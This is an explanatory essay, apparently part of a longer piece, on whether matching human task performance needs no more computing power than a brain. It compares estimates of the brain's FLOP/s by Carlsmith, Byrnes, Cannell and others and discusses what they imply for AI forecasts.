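# Does human-level task performance need more computing power than a human brain?

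## What the claim says and where it comes from

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. Behind this comparison is an argument that the brain sets an upper limit on the computing power a machine needs to match people at tasks. People use their brains to write software, review scientific papers and answer letters, and a brain does a finite amount of processing. So there is at least one way of doing each of those jobs that needs no more processing than a brain supplies, and a computer with that much processing power and the right program could do them too.

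*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks what evidence the brain provides that a computer with a given amount of processing power could perform any task a human brain can. It defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, the input could be an English description of a software problem, and the output could be working code delivered within an hour. The definition doesn't depend on how the computer gets from input to output or whether it is conscious.

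### The brain budget of a task

Processing is usually measured in floating point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. A FLOP count is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, is enough to do what a brain does, and he found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

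Multiplying that rate by the time a person takes gives what we can call the brain budget of a task:

brain budget (FLOP) = a brain's worth of processing (FLOP/s) × seconds a person needs

For the one-hour software problem, 3,600 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. A machine can perform those operations quickly or slowly. The Nvidia V100, a chip that Carlsmith priced at roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and would need ten hours at that speed. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need six minutes.

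The budget covers inference compute, the computation used to run a finished AI system on a task. Training compute, the computation used to build the system, can be much larger. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

### Counting the bricks in one bridge

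Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why studying the brain might show how much computing power is enough for human-level task performance, but not the minimum needed. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is brick, you can count the bricks; if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. You still wouldn't know the minimum, because you have studied only one bridge and have not derived a limit on how efficiently people can build them.

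The brain can use far more processing than a task requires. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many nerve impulses, while a computer does it in one FLOP. For other tasks the gap may be small. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's processing would be close to the minimum required as well as an upper limit on it. Carlsmith did not investigate this suggestion, and his conclusions do not depend on it.

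### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that human-level task performance needs no more computing power than a human brain may mean any of three things. The in-principle bound is the claim that some program can do the task within that limit, though perhaps nobody will ever find it. The practical bound is the claim that the programs people actually find and use will do the task within that limit. The third claim is that a system within the limit will perform well enough to compete with rivals that are free to use more computing power.

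The bridge analogy supports only the in-principle bound. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside what he calls findability constraints, which are limits on the systems that training and engineering could actually produce, and warns that the right software "may be very hard to create".

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) writes that the computation a brain uses is an upper bound on what it takes to run a human-level system, and adds, "Everyone agrees so far". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human abilities.) He then describes one school that expects AI to become far more efficient than the brain and another that expects it to remain much less efficient for a long time. The distinction matters because someone in the second school can consistently accept the bound in principle and reject it in practice. Many forecasters may hold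 a similar view. When Byrnes wrote, in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is 300 times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Some of those forecasters may instead have assumed a higher figure for the brain, and few of them explained their reasoning.

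Suppose the best existing program for the one-hour software problem uses 10^21 FLOP. That is nearly 300 times the budget, so the practical bound is false for that task. The in-principle bound is unaffected, because a programmer with an ordinary brain still does the job in an hour.

Byrnes replies to two objections of this kind. The first is that the earliest human-level systems will be so inefficient that they can barely run on the biggest computer cluster available. If so, the practical bound fails at first but may hold later, once engineers have improved the programs. Byrnes doubts the premise, since far more experimenting goes on with small clusters than with giant ones. The second objection is that a larger system will almost always be more capable than a smaller one, so it hardly matters what a single desktop machine can do in absolute terms. Even if a small system does everything a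 person does, within budget, its owner may lose to somebody with a better one. This objection applies under a relative standard, where work must beat what rivals produce, but not under a fixed standard, where work only has to reach a set level. Byrnes replies that some of the capabilities he worries about most, such as being able to create a pandemic, are a matter of absolute level.

### What the argument takes for granted

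Anyone who rejects the in-principle bound has to dispute the step from brain to computer. Carlsmith assumes that a sufficiently powerful conventional computer can perform the brain's tasks. He notes that the assumption has wide support inside and outside science, lists the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among the sceptics, and does not argue the point. He also needs a way to estimate how many FLOP/s would do the same work as the brain, though he need not assume that the brain itself performs anything resembling a FLOP. That estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the true figure were 10^18, the bound would be higher, but the logic of the argument would be the same.

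A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer, which FLOP/s does not measure. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections in a large brain simulation, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and notes that his figures therefore do not show which actual machines could match a person.

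The claim also assumes that the compute used for earlier learning doesn't count. It counts the brain's compute only from when the person starts the task, after decades of learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a thirty-year-old's brain has already used about 10^24 FLOP, none of which is included in the figure for a one-hour task. Leaving it out is fair if the comparison is with a trained system whose training compute is also left out. However, Byrnes finds that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for a brain than for a system extrapolated from today's language models, and says he has no great explanation.

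The person and the machine must also have the same time and the same tools. Carlsmith's sample tasks all have a time limit: an hour for the software problem, a week to referee a paper for the journal *Nature*, and six hours for a university mathematics competition. He notes that many tasks also require a body or information-processing outside the brain, and for those he counts only the brain's share. An engineer who runs a simulation on a workstation uses the workstation's FLOP as well as her brain's. A program without the workstation would face a harder task, so its budget would need to include the workstation's FLOP as well as the brain's.

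Finally, the claim depends on which human sets the standard for "human-level". Carlsmith has a generic brain in mind and excludes a "superbrain" that could equal the best person at everything. Byrnes sets the bar at John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. The choice makes little difference to the in-principle bound, because human brains vary in size by only about a factor of two, while the bound is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. The choice matters a good deal for the practical bound. Byrnes is quite confident that a von Neumann-level system requires important new ideas, but much less confident that passing Metaculus's easier test does. He suggests that a very large version of existing language models might pass it, and such a system could be expensive to run.

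### From dates to running costs

The comparison with the brain first became prominent as a way to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s the orthodox view was that existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. Moravec, who had been trying to make computers see, had concluded that they were too slow. He put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. A decade or so later it was 10^14, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

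The last of these forecasts, and the well-known one, is Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Supercomputers of the time were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he saw no reason why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He also foresaw that training would be separated from use, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and robots receiving copies of the result. In comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson disputed that progress followed processing speed. He argued that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided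 because they thought speed was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and faster chips need not help with those. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and enormous stores of accumulated knowledge.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He called hardware of that capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. He was right that hardware alone is not sufficient, but his argument does not show that this much is necessary, because a different design might match human performance with less computing power.

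We can roughly check both forecasts against 2023 prices. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, cost about $30,000 and performed at most 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000. If we count a FLOP as one of Moravec's instructions, that is slightly better than he forecast and about 1/150 of Kurzweil's figure. Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware; Byrnes wrote in January 2023 that nobody had it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) explains why the two dates can differ. Human-level AI will come later than hardware parity if software uses hardware less efficiently than the brain does, and earlier if software uses it more efficiently.

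More recent authors have used the brain figure for other purposes. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in a study of how much computation it would take to train advanced systems. Byrnes examined whether governments could monitor human-level AI, and thought it 75% likely that a single 2023 gaming PC could run it, which would make monitoring very difficult. Barnett (2023), in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, used the brain figure to estimate quickly what it would cost to run AI workers. At his assumed price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an hour of a brain's worth of processing costs $9.

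Barnett then asked how large an AI workforce the world's hardware could support. He estimated that existing AI chips were worth less than $75 billion and could together deliver no more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, that would support at most about ten million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of about three billion. He concluded that even if the software appeared overnight, an economic explosion within four years was very unlikely.

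Barnett made the result conditional on software exactly as efficient as the brain, and it depends heavily on that condition. He presents ten million as the most workers the chips could sustain. But if a brain's worth of processing is a ceiling on what a worker needs, then ten million is the fewest those chips could support with the best possible software, and programs more efficient than the brain would allow more. Ten million is a maximum only if the brain figure is read as a forecast of how much computing power real programs will need, which is a stronger claim than either the in-principle or the practical bound. The answer is also inversely proportional to the brain estimate: at 10^13 FLOP/s the same chips would support a billion workers, and at 10^17 only a hundred thousand.

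## How much computation a human brain performs

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, over which Barnett's workforce estimate falls from a billion to a hundred thousand, comes mainly from counting the signals that pass between brain cells. Carlsmith (2020) calls this the mechanistic method and describes it alongside three others in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of a longer study. The other methods scale up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, start from the brain's energy supply, or compare how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put the most weight on the mechanistic method.

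### Counting signals between cells

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists call the usual size of that change the synapse's weight. A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, mostly on branches called dendrites, and their combined effect determines whether it fires.

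Simulating all the chemistry involved would take an absurd amount of computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put it at 10^43 FLOP/s in 2008 for a simulation that follows single molecules. Carlsmith leaves most of the chemistry out, on the ground that what happens inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduced every cell's signals would do whatever the brain does with them. Its cost has three parts:

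total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other kinds of signalling

Estimating the first part takes the most work, and it starts with the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. The brain has an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The number is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The average firing rate is harder to settle. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average near that. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. A 2003 calculation by Lennie found that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second. The result rose to 0.94 under assumptions that all understated the energy used per spike,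 and an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them. But the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10, and an average of 10 would raise the top of his range tenfold.

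Each arriving spike then needs some computation. In the simplest model it needs one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition need not be precise: most of the studies Carlsmith cites put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would do, where a standard FLOP uses 32. A real synapse's effect also rises and fades over time, and Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, budgeted 40 FLOP to reproduce that shape. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves room for things he may have missed. The two ends of his range are therefore:

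low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Uncertainty about the computation needed per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between these figures, and uncertainty about the synapse count and firing rate accounts for one each. Taking the middle of each input's range on a logarithmic scale gives 10^15. The estimate reaches either end only if all three inputs are at their lowest or all three are at their highest, which is unlikely if their errors are independent.

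This count includes no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at each tick of a clock. At a thousand ticks a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, however few spikes there are. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem and doubts that the brain's tasks require them. The choice between counting spikes and counting ticks matters more than any of his three inputs, and it is also part of the dispute, discussed below, over running such a program on real chips.

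### Whole neurons, learning and slower signals

A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. A simple threshold rule, like those in artificial neural networks, takes 1 FLOP per neuron, and applying it to 10^11 neurons every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model does more than the brain's tasks require. His range for computing when neurons fire is again 10^13 to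 10^17 FLOP/s.

A 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues suggests a much higher figure. They trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Nearly all the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. When the team removed it from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

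Carlsmith takes this as some evidence for a high figure, but not strong evidence. The team expected that a smaller network might work, and it set the demanding target of predicting both voltages and individual spikes very precisely. The computation needed to predict something can also far exceed any useful computation that thing performs. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach one living neuron a task that normally takes a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

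Dario Amodei, another adviser on Carlsmith's report, argues that dendrites can't add much computation. He suggests that they mostly apply simple threshold-like operations to groups of inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and one threshold operation takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If ten dendritic branches each handle 100 inputs and apply their own threshold, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these operations than it has inputs, which limits the increase to about 11 times. However, this limit assumes a program that processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts operations only for spikes, so if the dendrites still need updating every millisecond, they could multiply his total by 100 or 1,000.

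Learning changes the synapses' weights, and neuroscientists don't agree on how. Classic rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network that doesn't learn. Some of the brain's other changes happen too rarely to add much. Over two weeks, for example, adult mice lost and regrew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, though he considers learning one of his largest uncertainties.

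He expects the remaining signals to add little computation. Neuropeptides, for instance, are larger molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them. A cell that releases the neuropeptide oxytocin sends out about one packet every few seconds. Such a signal may change behaviour a great deal and still require little computation, because it is slow and does not target individual cells.

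None of these figures comes from a working model of a brain. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. A shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscientific techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, and they found interesting structure in the data, but they could not work out how the chip organises its processing. Because the brain is so poorly understood, experts' answers depend heavily on whether they start with simple models and want evidence before adding anything, or start with the full biology and want evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith also warns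 that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures than the field as a whole.

### Scaling up from the visual system

The functional method estimates the brain's computation without counting synapses. Researchers find out how much computation a machine needs to do a job that part of the brain does, then scale that figure up to the whole brain.

The retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million fibres. It detects edges and motion, anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Moravec assumed that it only detected edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations a second. Artificial networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, though Carlsmith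 is very unsure how they would scale to a million cells. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's estimate by this range gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and scaling up the network-based estimate gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, even though researchers know the retina's job, inputs and outputs better than those of most neural circuits.

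The visual cortex, which processes what the retina sends, gives a second estimate. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The calculation for the whole brain is:

brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × extra computation needed to match human vision fully ÷ share of the brain doing the task

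Carlsmith includes the extra factor because such networks make mistakes that people don't, and sort pictures into only a thousand or so categories. In his middle case, the factor is 100, the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, and the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His low case starts at 10^13 and his high case reaches 3 × 10^17. He calls his values for the extra factor and the share of the visual cortex used for the task "very made-up". That share is hard to estimate because the visual cortex is also involved in movement, prediction and learning. He still takes the exercise as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. An estimate well above that would require assuming that the network does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to model 1% of the primary visual cortex.

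Estimates based on communication disagree in a similar way. Christiano judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts estimated that 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable signal per second, and AI Impacts multiplied by that ratio to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

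### What the brain's energy allows

Erasing a bit of information, so that a physical system no longer holds any trace of it, releases heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer on the same power could perform up to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit, or about 10^21 FLOP/s if each erased eight. The multiplier circuits in today's chips erase several hundred bits per FLOP, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

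This physical limit caps how many FLOP the brain could perform if it performed FLOP, but the brain may instead work in a way that erases few bits yet takes many FLOP to reproduce. In theory, a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures. The case for the limit therefore rests mostly on the judgement, which several of Carlsmith's experts held with confidence, that real brains are nowhere near that efficient. Byrnes supports this judgement by pointing out that an axon carrying a spike uses energy along its whole length while only moving a bit from one place to another. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, but he doesn't believe that each spike represents millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

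Jacob Cannell, in the essay *Brain Efficiency*, objects to the usual figure because the minimum of kT ln 2 applies only to a bit that is as likely to be wrong as right, or to one that takes forever to switch. A reliable bit needs up to about one electronvolt, some 50 times as much, and carrying it along a wire takes more. At one electronvolt per bit, 20 watts would be enough for only about 10^20 erasures a second. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for something its size. That would lower the maximum amount of computation a brain could be doing, but also mean that the brain wastes far less energy than Byrnes supposes.

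Carlsmith weighed all four methods to reach his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and he put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He found the reasons for going below his main range stronger than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant. The brain also had to fit inside a skull, run on the energy the body could supply, and evolve through changes to earlier brains.

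### Simulating cells or rewriting their algorithm

Byrnes starts from the same method and argues for 10^14 FLOP/s or less. He thinks 10^14 is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10^15, because the higher figure rests on an unexplained number in a talk and on generous rounding. Cortical cells with thousands of synapses each are not typical of the whole brain. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and 1 FLOP per spike to 100. These choices alone lower the total to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

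His larger disagreement is about what a computer would have to do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them, which gives the same answer but is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons is like simulating the chip, and that a programmer who understood what the neurons were computing could write that computation directly for the machine. He would reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this, though he says he offers no justification for that number. The full reduction would lower the requirement to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s.

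In December 2025 he added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who set out to write a perfectly faithful emulator for it struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times as fast. Yet in the 1990s, less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25 megahertz machines. The pictures were not always identical and some games needed patches, but a player would have noticed little difference. Another emulator, which simulates every transistor in very old arcade machines, could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer available in 2011.

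The brain also does some computation that would be unnecessary on a chip. Byrnes believes the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and holds most of its neurons, exists largely to compensate for how slowly neurons pass signals. Some processing also goes to smell and other functions that contribute nothing to science or engineering, though he thinks dropping these would only cut the computation by about half.

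The examples are good evidence that a cell-by-cell count overstates what the best program would need. Carlsmith similarly notes that his method would overestimate an ordinary computer's power if it were used to add up the computation needed to simulate the computer's parts. But the people who wrote fast emulators knew what the console's chips were for. Nobody has a comparable description of the brain, and the experiment on the 6502 suggests that one would be hard to produce with present methods. The reduction Byrnes describes therefore lowers the in-principle bound, but it lowers the practical bound only if somebody finds the rewritten program.

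### Sparse circuits on dense hardware

Cannell accepts 10^14 spikes through synapses a second as the better central estimate but, in a reply to Byrnes's essay, disputes that a chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could keep up. Byrnes had in mind the RTX 4090, a graphics processor (GPU) for gaming PCs that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. GPUs reach speeds like this only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Most possible connections between neighbouring neurons don't exist, but they still appear in the grid as zeroes, and the chip does as much computation for a zero as for any other number. Cannell estimates that zeroes outnumber real connections in the cortex by about ten to one, which turns 10^14 synapses into a grid of 10^15 entries. Processing the whole grid 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

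Cannell's figure of 10^17 is a thousand times Byrnes's. A factor of ten comes from counting connections that don't exist, and a factor of 100 comes from counting moments when a connection exists but no spike is crossing it, so none of the difference comes from neuroscience. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI hardware, got a similar figure, 6.8 × 10^16, from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and a thousand updates a second. Cannell's figure may well be right for what existing GPUs would have to do to run a copy of the brain's circuit, but it doesn't measure how much arithmetic the task requires. Chips that skip operations on zeroes would avoid some of the extra work, and Carlsmith mentions hardware designed for that purpose.

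Cannell's second objection is about memory and would hold even if the arithmetic took no time. A GPU running a single brain has to fetch the weight of each connection from memory every time it updates the network, and it uses each weight only once per update. This takes about one byte of memory traffic per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can move 10^12 bytes a second, so one brain would need a hundred of them.

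*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's slow pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Running the circuit would therefore take about a thousand GPUs, which could run a thousand copies at once. If the copies share weights, each weight fetched from memory can be used for all of them, and the computation per brain is about one GPU's worth. The memory problem is therefore most serious for Byrnes's claim about a single gaming PC. A company with a data centre could share the memory among many copies, at least until they had learned different things and no longer had the same weights.

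Moving so much data also takes power. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits from memory chips three centimetres away uses almost 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would draw about 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the weights stay in place and only the neurons' signals travel long distances. Byrnes doesn't think energy is important here, because a machine using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost $2 an hour to run at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At the same price, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour, more than many workers earn, though sharing each read among many copies would reduce the cost per copy.

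### How much a brain has to store

Byrnes's main answer to the memory objection is that a rewritten program would not need 10^14 weights. He estimates that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information that a program would have to keep. He reasons that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of information a language model holds, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. He guesses that one person's knowledge of this kind would compress to about 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex would hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He gets the same total by supposing that a person permanently stores 100 bits every second for 25 years. The RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

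On these figures, the brain has a thousand synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes suggests this is because a synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, each small patch learns to detect edges in its own part of the scene, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and apply the same weights everywhere.

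Byrnes corrected the estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of that many books, well compressed, might take up 3 gigabytes, but Peek also remembered phone books, which compress badly. Byrnes now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. This no longer fits in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second. He also conceded that he had not distinguished carefully between the information a brain holds and its capacity to hold more. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be true. Byrnes is still 75% confident that a gaming PC would be enough, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and thinks a program would seldom need the spare capacity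 while it was working.

Cannell replies that the amount of information is a poor guide to the size of an efficient circuit, because compressed information takes more computation to use. Some neural networks store a three-dimensional scene very compactly but have to use all their weights to work out a single point in it. A large table takes more space, but looking up the point takes only a few steps. If the brain also uses extra storage to save computation, a program with a thousandth of its storage would need more arithmetic than the brain does. Byrnes doubts this because, by his rough count, the language model GPT-3 uses fewer FLOP than the brain's language areas for a comparable amount of thinking. By Cannell's count, they use about the same. Neither has measured the trade-off between storage and computation, and it is the weakest point in the case for 10^14 on a small machine.

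### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | Detecting edges and motion, at the same cost across the brain |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | Spikes arriving at synapses, decisions to fire, and learning |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Classifying pictures, scaled up by share of neurons |
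| Byrnes | 10^14 or less | The brain's algorithm, rewritten for a computer |
| Christiano, communication | 10^14 or less | Movement of information, compared with one V100 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Signals across synapses, converted at supercomputers' ratio |
| Retina networks, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | Predicting the firing of the retina's output cells |
| Cannell | 10^17 | The brain's circuit on a GPU, including zeroes and idle synapses |
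| Landauer's limit at 20 watts | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | The most FLOP an ideal computer could perform on the brain's power |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | Predicting each neuron's voltage and spikes very precisely |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, highest case | 10^43 | The behaviour of single molecules |

Averaging these estimates would make no sense. The largest, in the last rows of the table, are for programs that copy biological detail the tasks may not need, while a program near Byrnes's figure would require an understanding of the brain that nobody has. Carlsmith's 10^15 remains a reasonable reference value because it doesn't depend on a rewritten algorithm or on the inefficiency of a particular chip.

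The spread in these estimates weakens any comparison between a machine and a brain. Suppose a program uses 10^19 FLOP to do a job that takes a person an hour. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, its budget for that hour is 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and the program exceeds it by a factor of nearly 300. At 10^15 FLOP/s the program exceeds the budget by a factor of about three, and at 10^17 it uses less than a thirtieth of it. For a one-hour job, a program is clearly within the budget only if it uses less than 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, the lowest plausible figure, and clearly over it only if it uses more than 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, the highest.

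A higher figure makes the ceiling less likely to be too low, but also less useful. Almost any program would stay under a ceiling based on 10^21 FLOP/s, so doing so would be little evidence of how its efficiency compares with a brain's. An error in the brain figure doesn't affect comparisons between two programs on the same task, because it changes both programs' ratios to the brain by the same factor.

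## Why many jobs may need only part of a brain

Whichever estimate of the brain's computing power we use, the brain budget of a task includes everything the brain does while the person works. Much of that processing may have nothing to do with the task. While a bookkeeper reconciles two ledgers, her brain also keeps her upright, listens for her name, registers smells and perhaps goes over a conversation from lunch. A program that reconciles ledgers needs none of this. Bookkeeping is also far too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for it, so the brain may do it inefficiently. The best program for the job may therefore need much less computing power than the budget, which would still be a correct upper limit.

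### Dropping what the job doesn't use

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out functions a job doesn't need. Byrnes expects that leaving out functions such as smell would cut the computation by about a factor of two. The visual cortex is a much larger candidate than smell, at 18% of the cortex by his estimate. A program that receives its ledgers as text could omit nearly all of it, but this would save less than a fifth of the cortex's work. Omitting the cerebellum would save less than its neuron count suggests, because it holds most of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses, which matter more for the computation.

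A brain region's size is also an unreliable guide to how much computing power leaving it out would save. Carlsmith's main estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses, so even a large region adds little to the total if few spikes arrive there while the bookkeeper works.

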